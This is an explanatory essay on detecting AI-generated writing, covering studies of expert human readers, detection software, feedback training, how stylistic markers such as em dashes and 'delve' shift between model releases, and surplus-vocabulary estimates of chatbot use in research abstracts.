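Both groups paid attention to vocabulary, but the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy or unusual word, while the frequent users knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the frequent users knew that people make more mistakes than chatbots. The inexperienced readers also tended to take any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a poor cue in journalism and produced many of their false positives.

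Some of the frequent users' best observations were about the people in the articles. Annotator 5 often checked whether quotations sounded natural, since the experts in chatbot articles tended to speak alike. Annotator 1 noticed that the same names kept appearing. In the first two rounds, 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. The other four readers missed this, although it must have been one of the strongest markers in the collection.

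Other cues are now out of date. One category describes AI text as avoiding dashes, and one reader cited an article's dashes as evidence that a person wrote it. Many people have since learned to see dashes as a sign of AI. Vocabulary could also mislead the frequent users. It came up in 31% of the explanations for their false positives, usually because a human journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

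Paraphrasing did little to hide the signs of AI writing. When the readers correctly identified a paraphrased article, they mentioned typical AI vocabulary 88% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o's unparaphrased articles. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, and it may have raised the figure by replacing some plain words with ones it uses often.

The guidebook worked better. Readers mentioned vocabulary in 57.1% of their correct explanations for o1-pro's ordinary articles, but in 42.3% for the humanized ones. However, o1-pro introduced a new sign by putting titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." before people's names far more often than journalists do. The readers found this round harder and gave 15.1% of their answers the lowest confidence rating.

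### When a reader's habits stop working

Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, judged 96% of the first 180 articles correctly, but then recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 humanized ones. The model used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human writer. Annotator 3 never mentioned formality when explaining judgments in the second and third rounds, but did so in 66.7% of explanations in the fourth round and 83.3% in the fifth.

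Annotator 2, a proofreader who had never used Claude, did worse in the second round. Their true positive rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and their false positive rate rose from zero to 30%. Russell and colleagues say that Annotator 2 relied more on AI vocabulary than the others did and didn't know which words Claude overuses. Three other readers without experience of Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles, so familiarity with the model wasn't essential.

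Unfamiliar vocabulary explains the missed AI articles better than it explains the false positives, because the human articles came from the same publications as before. Annotator 2 may have found fewer of the usual AI words and started flagging articles on weaker evidence.

These false positives would cause serious trouble outside a test. If someone with Annotator 2's second-round rates judged 100 articles, 10 of them by AI, they would flag 8 of the AI articles and 27 of the 90 human ones. More than three quarters of the articles they flagged would be human-written. Even Annotator 1, one of the best readers overall, wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human articles in the humanized round.

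### Why the majority did better

A majority vote corrects a reader's mistakes when the other readers don't share them. If each of five readers catches a share *p* of AI articles and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three catch a given article is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that all five readers catch an AI article, the second that exactly four do, and the third that exactly three do. With *p* at 0.927, the terms are 0.685, 0.270 and 0.042, and they sum to about 0.997. A single reader would miss one AI article in 14, but the majority would miss only about one in 290. By the same reasoning, if five readers each flag 3.3% of human articles, the majority would flag only about one in 2,800.

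Independence here means that if one reader misses an article, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it. This is doubtful when readers rely on the same cues. Suppose one AI article in ten contains none of the familiar phrases, and each reader catches half of those articles and 97.4% of the others. Each reader still averages 92.7%. But the majority also catches only half of the difficult articles and nearly all of the others, so it catches about 95% of AI articles overall.

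The majority's only mistake fits this pattern. According to Russell and colleagues, the three readers who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure didn't find enough signs of AI in either to call the article AI-generated.

Otherwise, the results look much as they would if the readers' mistakes were independent. In that case, given how well each reader did in each round, we would expect the majority to miss about 1.2 of the 150 AI articles, and it missed one. But one mistake is far too few to show whether the readers' errors were related. It probably helped that they paid attention to different things. Annotator 1 noticed names, Annotator 4 noticed the flow of the article and Annotator 5 noticed the quotations. When Annotator 3 stopped catching AI articles altogether, the other four could still form a majority.

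The panel's majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but a panel with a true false positive rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

### Comparison with software

Russell and colleagues also ran several detection programs on the same articles. These are the shares of AI articles that some of them caught:

| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
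|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram, version trained on humanized text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars, standard setting | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

Pangram was the only detector that matched the readers' majority, and in the humanized round it wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 human articles. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT score a text by how predictable its words are to a language model, so rewording an AI-generated text can make them misclassify it, even if it keeps the fake quotations and cheerful conclusion that human readers can notice.

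The readers could also explain their decisions, but they were slow and expensive. Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per judgement, or about $14 for a panel of five to judge one article.

The software has improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models who had written each text and told them to explain their answers. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94%. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and the current version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

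One of Desai's colleagues works for Pangram. Most of the texts come from public collections that the models may have seen in training, but accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain much of the result. GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the test, cost $27 per 1,000 documents. The five readers beat most of the software available in early 2025, but they might not beat the best current models, even on the same articles.

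### Does using a chatbot teach people to recognise its prose?

Russell and colleagues' tests suggest that the kind of chatbot use matters. One of the four inexperienced readers worked in finance and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, but not for writing. Another was a writer who had used ChatGPT only a few times. The five successful readers had experience of both writing and frequent chatbot use. People who edit a chatbot's drafts have to look closely at the wording, which people who ask it for recipes may not do. This explanation is plausible, but with so few readers it is only a guess. Careful readers may instead be more likely to take editing jobs.

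Milička and colleagues asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used language models and found no significant relation between their answers and their ability to recognise AI text. This doesn't contradict Russell and colleagues, because the question covered every kind of use. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in ability between daily chatbot users and people who never use chatbots.

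Knowing the subject of a text doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists two very small tests of this. In one, six recreational athletes and professional coaches often couldn't tell whether AI had written a half-marathon training plan. In the other, eight experienced reviewers had difficulty doing the same for research abstracts about shoulder and elbow surgery. Milička and colleagues summarise a test of essays by learners of English, in which experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays but couldn't classify the weaker ones. The teachers may not have expected a chatbot to write a bad essay.

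Wang and colleagues tested language-technology specialists and found them highly accurate. This is the closest independent support for Russell and colleagues' findings, although the specialists mostly had the easier task of judging pairs of texts.

### Learning from a list of signs

The guidebook from Russell and colleagues' tests contains about 150 words and phrases that the five readers associated with AI. Some are useful markers, such as "tapestry" and "testament". Others are "life", "health", "community" and "such as", which almost every journalist uses. The readers evidently didn't flag every article that contained a listed word, so they must have judged how often such words appeared and what surrounded them, which people can't learn from a list.

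Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to judge the articles. When GPT-4o also explained its reasoning, the guidebook raised its average true positive rate from 42% to 78%, but also raised its false positive rate from 2% to about 10%. GPT-4o detected only one of the 30 humanized articles, but this was an unfair test of the guidebook because o1-pro had written those articles with instructions to avoid everything in it.

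The guidebook did not improve o1's judgements in this way, and in some rounds it made o1 miss more AI articles. Neither result shows how much a person would gain from reading the guidebook, and there seems to be no published experiment on that. The best evidence about people is still the training experiment by Clark and colleagues, which used GPT-3. Milička and colleagues note that its participants improved significantly only with practice examples, and that written instructions alone had no significant effect.

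### Learning from correction

Milička and colleagues tested whether people could work out the signs for themselves if told after each answer whether they were right. They took many kinds of text from Koditex, a collection of Czech writing and speech, and had GPT-4o continue each one from its first 500 words. They then cut GPT-4o's continuation and the real one to about 100 words each, which gave them 672 pairs of passages with similar topics and styles.

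Each participant saw 17 of these pairs, plus three that checked whether they were paying attention. For each pair, they said which passage was easier to read, which one they thought a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The software randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the correct answer after every pair, and the other saw only their overall result at the end.

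The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. Because participants were assigned at random, the feedback very probably caused the difference. These scores are for pairs of texts and, on the same bell-curve assumptions as before, correspond to about 61% and 54% on single texts. The improvement was useful, but the participants were still far less accurate than Russell and colleagues' five readers, who had whole articles to examine and long experience with chatbots.

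The group with feedback improved during the experiment. Each further pair multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, so ten more pairs multiplied them by 1.7, which would take a reader from 55% to about 67% correct. The group without feedback did not improve significantly. In *TURING*, participants improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% over the test. Judging many texts doesn't seem to help people much unless they find out which judgements were wrong.

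Some participants without feedback were wrong most of the time, presumably because they kept using a rule that favoured the wrong passage. The group with feedback had no such cluster. Participants found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but a common rule was to assume that a person had written the more readable one. The odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed more readable for participants without feedback, and 3.4 times as high for those with it. Feedback on 17 pairs therefore weakened the mistaken rule but didn't eliminate it.

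Participants without feedback also expected AI to sound formal and carefully prepared, and they did better when GPT-4o's passage fitted this expectation. Among participants with feedback, whether the passage fitted made no significant difference, so they had apparently stopped relying on the stereotype.

Average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). But without feedback, more confident answers were less likely to be right, and people who chose the highest confidence level were wrong more than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually right. For a teacher who acts only when certain, this may matter more than the ten-point gain in accuracy.

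Feedback didn't help the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, probably because the short AI-generated and human-written profiles didn't differ in ways they could learn to see. GPT-4o's continuations seem to have contained more reliable signs.

Milička and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement lasted or carried over to other models. All their AI passages came from one version of GPT-4o, which was set to always choose the most probable next word. This may have made its style unusually consistent. Annotator 2 had trouble with Claude, which suggests that people who learn to recognise one model's prose may not recognise another's.

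### Other genres and newer models

Russell and colleagues tested their five readers on professionally edited journalism in American English, so the results may not apply to student essays or emails. In a pilot study, they also tried short stories from a Reddit forum. Their averages imply that Annotator 1 caught about 97% of the AI stories, while the four inexperienced readers caught 62.5%. But the human stories were full of capital letters and abbreviations such as "u" for "you", which made the test easier. Russell and colleagues chose articles for the main tests because they wanted texts that someone might seriously try to pass off as human.

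The tests also included no models newer than those of 2024. No one seems to have published a replication with frequent users and 2026 models. When Dibia discussed readers' ability in September 2026, the evidence that frequent users do better was still Russell and colleagues' study. All three of its researchers worked with Desai and colleagues on the November 2026 paper, but that paper tests how well language models recognise authors.

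We can't safely infer from detection software how the five readers would do now. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested existing detectors on stories by models released after the detectors' training data ended. A detector called ProseLens caught 98.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's stories and 83.2% of GPT-6 Astra's, but only 41.2% of Claude Opus 5's and 17.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Pangram 4 caught at least 99.2% of each model's stories. Both programs could recognise older chatbots' writing, as Annotators 3 and 4 could before o1-pro, but we couldn't have predicted from that which program would fail on a new model.

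## How the markers change from one model release to the next

A list of markers describes the models that existed when somebody compiled it. "Delve" was a good marker in 2023 and 2024, and frequent em dashes were a good one in 2025, but neither is much help in recognising text from the newest models. Those models have other habits that few readers know about. Developers made some of these changes on purpose, while others look like accidents of training.

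### From "delve" to "this matters"

The table lists the best-documented markers chronologically. The early dates are approximate because Wikipedia's editors can date an edit to the day but seldom know which model wrote it, and people keep using old models after new ones come out.

| Period | Models of the time | Typical markers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Statements about being a language model, "it is important to note", "in summary" |
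| 2023–2024 | GPT-4 | "delve", "tapestry", travel-brochure praise |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "testament", "pivotal moment", lists with bold labels |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Frequent em dashes, remarks about press coverage |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as they then were | "significant", "increasingly", "consequences", little punctuation |
| Mid-September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "rather than", "not simply", "need not" |
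| Mid-September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "is genuinely", "single most" |
| Mid-September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "furthermore", "absolutely", "highly" |
| Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters", "dependable", "can help you" |

Passages collected by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup show the same drift. One from June 2023 described the Ethiopian town of Alamata as "nestled" in a breathtaking region and part of a "diverse tapestry". One from September 2024 called the founding of Catalonia's statistics office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics". A March 2026 draft about a patent said only that the system "has been associated with" uses such as emptying swimming pools. The editors call this last habit a vague expression of connection. For example, a chatbot might describe a company's chief executive as "associated with leadership" of the company.

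The periods overlap a good deal. A text about Bangladesh from April 2025 still has "vibrant" and "pivotal moment". The editors' examples of vague connection go back to March 2025, long before the editors ranked it among the most common signs.

The editors also say that older models such as GPT-4 praised things openly, while newer ones are subtler and tend to avoid superlatives like "the best". That may describe ChatGPT better than Claude, since Druck found "the most powerful" 24 times as often in articles by Claude Opus 5.5 as in articles by GPT-6 Astra.

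The later rows of the table rest on better evidence than the early ones. In two studies for 2026, known models wrote about the same subjects as human authors, so the source of each text was certain.

### Two comparisons from 2026

For the study that Hindustan Times reprinted, *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write their own versions of its articles from summaries, without searching the web. The human and AI texts contained 1.2 million words in 55,940 sentences. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style in general, the newspaper also compared the AI texts with journalism from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and with excerpts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022.

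The chatbots no longer used "delve", and "tapestry" had become rarer. They preferred long words, often of Latin origin, and nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". Gemini and Claude did this most. All the chatbots used fewer commas and semicolons than people did, and hardly any brackets. *The Economist* attributes this partly to long sentences, with "and" as the most overused word, and partly to the absence of quotations from experts. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest of all.

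One weakness is that a language model wrote the summaries, and a chatbot that expands another chatbot's summary may pick up some of its vocabulary. Some of the Latinate words may therefore have come from the summaries. Zamaraeva and colleagues saw something similar with "rather than", which GPT models used more when they started from 2026 abstracts than from 2019 ones.

In the second study, published in September, Druck and two colleagues compared web articles. Nine models each wrote one article on each of 10,000 topics, for a total of 90,000. The models saw only a summary of each original, according to TecnoAndroid's *Testi scritti dall'AI*, so they couldn't copy its wording.

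Druck and his colleagues then counted words, phrases of two or three words, and patterns with a gap in them, such as "less like a ... and more like". They found nearly 13,000 markers, which they defined as anything that was common enough to measure and that a model used at least twice as often as people did. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a ... and more like" about 105 times as often as people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers like "absolutely" 13 times as often. GPT-6 Astra stood out for corrective contrasts, which it used about 12 times as often as people.

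Astra also used a set of well-known markers, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers, so a reader who checked the articles for those words would have been slightly more likely to suspect the human-written ones.

Graphite is a search-marketing company, so it has a commercial interest in how people think about AI-written web articles. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that Gizmodo advised caution about the results for this reason. But Graphite has published the articles and the counts, so anyone can repeat the work. *The Economist*'s article gives far fewer figures.

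### How much of an old list still works

Druck found that 65% of the markers were specific to one family of models (GPT, Claude or Gemini). Someone who has learned to recognise ChatGPT's prose therefore can't expect to find most of the same phrases in Claude's, as the proofreader in Russell and colleagues' tests discovered.

Markers also change between models in the same family. Astra had around 3,700 markers, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the markers found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

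The 45% sounds worse for readers than it is, because it is a share of the two lists combined. If each model had 3,700 markers, then

number of different markers = (3,700 + 3,700) ÷ 1.45 ≈ 5,100

and 45% of those, or about 2,300, would appear on both lists. That is 62% of Sol's markers. Somebody with a complete list for Sol would find that more than half of it still worked on Astra.

The cutoff probably exaggerates the turnover too. A phrase that falls from 2.1 times the human rate to 1.9 times drops off the list, although no reader could notice the difference.

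But of the 3,700 phrases, people remember only the famous ones, and these have been fading. Druck tracked 11 well-known markers separately and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50% between the oldest and newest models in each family.

The totals are also a poor measure of how many habits a model has, because a reader would call several of the counted phrases one habit. Druck's list for Claude Opus 5.5 includes "this matters" (116 times the human rate) and "why ... matters" (92 times). The Russian business magazine Инк adds "matters because" (146 times) and "this matters because", which the human writers never used.

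### What an em dash is worth now

Astra used em dashes at a rate 88% below the human rate, or 12 for every 100 in the same amount of human text. The likelihood ratio for a single dash is therefore 0.12. If we mixed equal amounts of Astra's text and human text and picked one dash at random, the chance that Astra wrote it would be 12 ÷ 112, or about 11%.

For a whole article the evidence is weaker, because some people use dashes constantly and others never do. Suppose that 60% of human articles contain dashes, averaging five each, and 20% of Astra's do, averaging 1.8. (These numbers are invented, but they give the right ratio, since 0.2 × 1.8 is 12% of 0.6 × 5.) The likelihood ratio is then 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33, for an article with at least one dash, and 80 ÷ 40, or 2, for an article without any. A dash makes Astra a less likely author and the absence of dashes makes it a slightly more likely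 one, but neither is strong evidence.

The ratios for other models are quite different. Druck's October update reports that Astra used em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5. Since Astra's rate was 0.12 times the human rate, GPT-5's was about 2.4 times the human rate (0.12 ÷ 0.05).

| Model | Em-dash rate, human rate = 1 | Chance that a random dash is the model's, given equal amounts of text |
|---|---|---|
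| GPT-5 | about 2.4 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.12 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 0.01 | under 1% |

A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a text usually doesn't know which one. If the four models in the table had each written a quarter of the suspected text, it would contain dashes at about 0.88 times the human rate, and a dash would be almost no evidence either way. In a text from late 2025, when GPT-5 was current, a dash would still be some evidence of AI writing. Инк concludes that the dash now points to a human author more often than to a neural network, which is true for Opus 5.5 but not for GPT-5.

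All these ratios apply to articles. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports counts by the model-comparison site Arena, in which Claude Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in chat. The same model used 2.92 per 1,000 words in Druck's articles. This fivefold difference is larger than many of the differences between models.

The measured change in em dash use between releases can depend on what counts as an em dash. A programmer's blog post, *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, describes how Opus 5 wrote two hyphens where an earlier Claude model had written an em dash. Druck treats two hyphens as an em dash, but software that searched only for the em dash character would have recorded a sudden drop.

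Popular belief doesn't yet reflect any of these changes. In an article from mid-2026, Drucker asks why AI *continues* to use the em dash so much.

### Whether chatbot prose is getting closer to human prose

*The Economist* concluded that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update, but Druck found no consistent trend. By his measure, Claude Opus 5 was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-6 Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1. The next Claude release, Opus 5.5, was closer still, scoring 0.052 against 0.064 for Opus 5 (a lower score means more human word use). Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

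Wikipedia's guide cites Graphite for the claim that chatbot output is not becoming more like human writing. That claim is now clearly too strong when applied to Claude's word choice.

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two collections of text use each word. Let *h* be a word's share of all words in the human articles, *a* its share in the AI articles, and *m* the average of the two. The word then contributes

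½ × [h × log₂(h ÷ m) + a × log₂(a ÷ m)]

and the divergence is the sum over all words. It is 0 if both collections use every word equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Common words dominate this sum. If people use a well-known marker word once per 100,000 words and a chatbot uses it 20 times, that word adds about 0.00008 to the divergence. If "and" makes up 2.5% of the human text and 3.5% of the chatbot's, it adds about 0.0006, nearly eight times as much, although few readers would notice the difference. A developer could remove dozens of well-known markers and hardly change the score, and a small shift in everyday words could easily cancel the improvement.

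*The Economist* looked at punctuation and sentence structure as well as words, so ChatGPT may have become more human in ways that Druck's score doesn't measure. Even for a single feature, whether a model has moved closer to human writing can depend on how the gap is measured. From GPT-5 to Astra, the em dash rate fell from 2.4 times the human rate to 0.12 times. The difference between model and human shrank from 1.4 to 0.88 times the human rate, but the ratio between them grew from 2.4 to about 8.

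The choice of models could matter too. *The Economist*'s study appeared in July, before Astra, and its conclusion covers chatbots in general. Druck's average score falls from 0.083 for the two older models (Opus 5 and Sol) to 0.081 for the two newer ones (Opus 5.5 and Astra). On average, then, the models get slightly closer to human prose, even though GPT gets further away.

The two studies also compared AI text with different kinds of human writing. *The Economist* used its own carefully edited articles, and Druck used ordinary web articles. A model that learned to write tighter prose might become more like the newspaper's articles and less like the web articles. This could explain why the newspaper found fewer commas in AI text than in its own articles, while Инк, summarising Druck's update, lists frequent commas among the features that most distinguish Opus 5.5 from people. But Opus 5.5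 came out after the newspaper's study and may simply use more commas than older models. Both studies found that chatbots use longer words than people do.

Druck's human articles also all date from before ChatGPT. This guarantees that people wrote them, but the language has changed since then. A new model that wrote exactly as people do in 2026 would look less human by this measure than one that wrote as people did in 2022. That might account for some of GPT's drift, though presumably it would have affected Claude as well.

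Druck's conclusion is better supported than *The Economist*'s, because he gives scores for each model and the magazine gives no figure for its trend. Neither study tested readers. Franzen (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that a lower divergence over thousands of articles doesn't show that anyone would mistake a particular article for a person's work.

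### What developers changed on purpose

Developers sometimes say what they are trying to change, and this is the best evidence that a change was deliberate. Formatting is the clearest case. In November 2024, Anthropic used standing instructions to ask Claude Sonnet 3.5 for Markdown. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offered developers a ready-made instruction that asks for flowing paragraphs, discourages bold type and forbids "a series of overly short bullet points". The guide also warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the instruction may make it leave out lists the reader needs.

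In November 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if a user's custom instructions told it to. Graphite gave every model the same prompt and didn't ask any of them to avoid known markers, so Astra's low rate is how the model writes by default. Altman's announcement was only about following users' instructions, so it can't explain that rate by itself, though it does show that OpenAI had been working on the problem.

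Anthropic has named some of Claude's marker words. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompts that the company publishes for its Claude apps. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous". OpenAI had earlier imposed a similar ban on mentioning goblins in Codex.

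Bans like these make a model's markers depend on where people use it. The instructions that Willison compared apply in Anthropic's own apps. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own instructions, so their users may still see "genuinely" often. The way instructions are written can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's guide warns that the formatting of a prompt may influence the formatting of the answer, and the published instructions for Fable 5.1 contain em dashes, which may encourage the model to use them.

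Anthropic has also tried to reduce what it calls mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a lesson from DAIR.AI Academy, quotes the company's suggested instruction against it. One example is writing "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying".

Druck adopted this definition and had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 topics from 0 to 100, without telling it who wrote them. Human articles averaged 6.65, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. Claude's score rose by 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5, then fell by 37% with Opus 5.5. The absolute scores depend on one model's judgment, and Opus 5 may judge its own flourishes poorly, but a drop this large is unlikely to be an artifact of the scoring.

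It also fits what Anthropic said when it released Opus 5.5. According to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"*, the company said it had worked on the quality and clarity of the model's writing and on how closely the model follows style instructions. TecnoAndroid reports that OpenAI made similar promises for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, including less jargon.

Druck told Franzen he suspects that developers test specifically for well-known markers, but he called this a guess. He also thinks developers control style less than people assume, because they can run only so many tests on a model. If he is right about both, the well-known markers should fade, and obscure ones should come and go more or less at random.

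### What changed along with the dashes

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is the newest model with detailed published counts. Its em-dash rate fell by 99% in Druck's articles, from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015, and by about 95% in Arena's chat answers, to 0.8. Such a large drop in one release, across two kinds of writing, was almost certainly deliberate.

Arena's other figures suggest that Opus 5.5 often puts a full stop where Opus 5 put a dash or a semicolon. Semicolons fell from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words, and the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03. At those lengths, 1,000 words contained about 82.4 sentences by Opus 5 and 99.7 by Opus 5.5, an increase of about 17. That is close to the number of dashes and semicolons that disappeared, which was about 19 per 1,000 words (14.4 dashes and 4.5 semicolons). The match could be a coincidence, since some dashes come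 in pairs and commas can replace them too. If it isn't, the sentences are shorter largely because the new model uses fewer dashes and semicolons.

Arena judged that 10 of its 12 measures of style had improved. However, Menow.fr says that hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably" were much more frequent than in Opus 5, which may be an unintended result of training the model to sound more measured.

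In Druck's articles, "is genuinely" was 26 times as frequent in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5. This change was probably deliberate, since Anthropic had objected to "genuinely" in its apps a few weeks earlier. The phrases that became more common are harder to explain as deliberate changes. "Can help you" appeared eight times as often in Opus 5.5 as in Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. Opus 5.5 also used "dependable" at 23 times the human rate, and it is hard to see why any developer would want that.

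Another marker of Opus 5.5 is the pattern "is more than a ... it", as in the invented sentence "A library is more than a building; it is a meeting place." The model used this pattern 98 times as often as people did. TecnoAndroid interprets it as the model's way around a ban on "It's not X, it's Y", but cites no evidence of such a ban. The explanation is plausible because both patterns correct one description with another, and a test that looked only for "not" would miss the new one. However, it holds only if the pattern was rarer in Opus 5.

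The total number of markers fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,666 in Opus 5, then only slightly to 2,548 in Opus 5.5. The overall drop was 32%, while the combined strength of the 11 well-known markers fell by 53% over the same period. The comparison is rough because number and strength are different quantities, but it fits Druck's guess that developers target the markers people complain about.

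## How writers respond once a marker is known

Developers and writers both react when a word becomes known as a sign of AI. Authors who write with chatbots can delete the word, tell the chatbot to avoid it, or keep it because they like it or haven't heard about its reputation. Research papers are a good place to look for these reactions because databases hold millions of dated papers.

### Counting surplus words

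Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how much biomedical authors use language models. Their method does not require deciding who wrote any particular abstract. They adapted it from pandemic research, in which statisticians compare a year's deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

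Their study covers 15.1 million English abstracts in PubMed from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024, leaving out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. Then

surplus = actual share in 2024 − expected share in 2024

"Potential" had a surplus of 5.2 percentage points, and "crucial" had a surplus of 3.7. If chatbots caused the surplus of "potential", they helped write at least 5.2% of the year's abstracts.

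Two years are weak evidence of a trend, but Kobak and colleagues applied the same method to every year from 2013. Until 2019, no word had a surplus above one point. Words about Covid did from 2020, but those were mostly nouns that named the new subject. In 2024, 454 words had an unusually large surplus, and 379 of them were words of style that could appear in a paper on any topic. Two thirds of these were verbs. Ordinary changes of fashion had not produced a comparable surplus of style words in the previous decade.

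To raise their minimum estimate, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rare words gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points, and a list of ten common words, such as "across", "insights" and "particularly", gave 13.4. They took the average, 13.5%, as the minimum share of 2024 abstracts written or edited with a language model, or about 200,000 papers a year. The lists share no words, so their agreement is some reassurance that the surplus is real. The true share could still be much higher, because both lists could miss most AI-assisted abstracts.

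The figure is a minimum for two reasons. A chatbot may have edited an abstract without adding any of the listed words, or it may have edited one that would have contained a listed word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to correct for the second. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", and they would have expected 33%. The surplus is 17 points, but chatbots could only have produced it among the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. The minimum is therefore 17 ÷ 67, or about 25%:

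minimum share = (actual share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The researchers then chose lists broad enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one of the words. Few such texts should therefore be missed, so they treated the result as an estimate of the true share of AI-assisted texts. For abstracts in PubMed Central, a collection of open-access papers, the estimate was 31% for 2024 and 68% for December 2025. For whole papers, it was 52% and 89%.

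These estimates depend heavily on how many papers would have contained a listed word without chatbots. In one calculation, 95% of papers from 2025 contained a listed word, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies an expected share of about 84%. An expected share of 88% would have lowered the estimate to 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted the trend to the years from 2018 to 2022, and it becomes less reliable the further they extend it. They see some support in a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used language models for help with writing.

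Some people may also have picked up the words from reading AI-assisted papers. The method counts someone who has started writing "underscore" unaided the same as someone who pasted it from ChatGPT. Other people avoid such words on purpose, which hides some AI use from the count. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be smaller than the effect of chatbots themselves.

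### "Delve" falls and "underscore" keeps rising

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) looked for signs that researchers were avoiding known markers of AI-generated prose. They counted words, month by month, in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted from 2018 to 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers can share papers without waiting for a journal.

In March and April 2024, Liang and colleagues published two widely read papers that named words ChatGPT overuses. The one on peer reviews listed "intricate", "meticulous" and "commendable", among others. The one on research papers listed "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". The average frequency of these words in arXiv abstracts began to fall in April. Use of "delve" peaked between January and March, then fell too.

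"Significant" and "additionally" kept rising until the end of 2024, even though Geng and Trotta had named both words in a paper that April. Geng and Trotta suggest that such common words don't make anyone suspicious, and that fewer authors had heard that they were markers. When they checked, their paper had 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two by Liang and colleagues.

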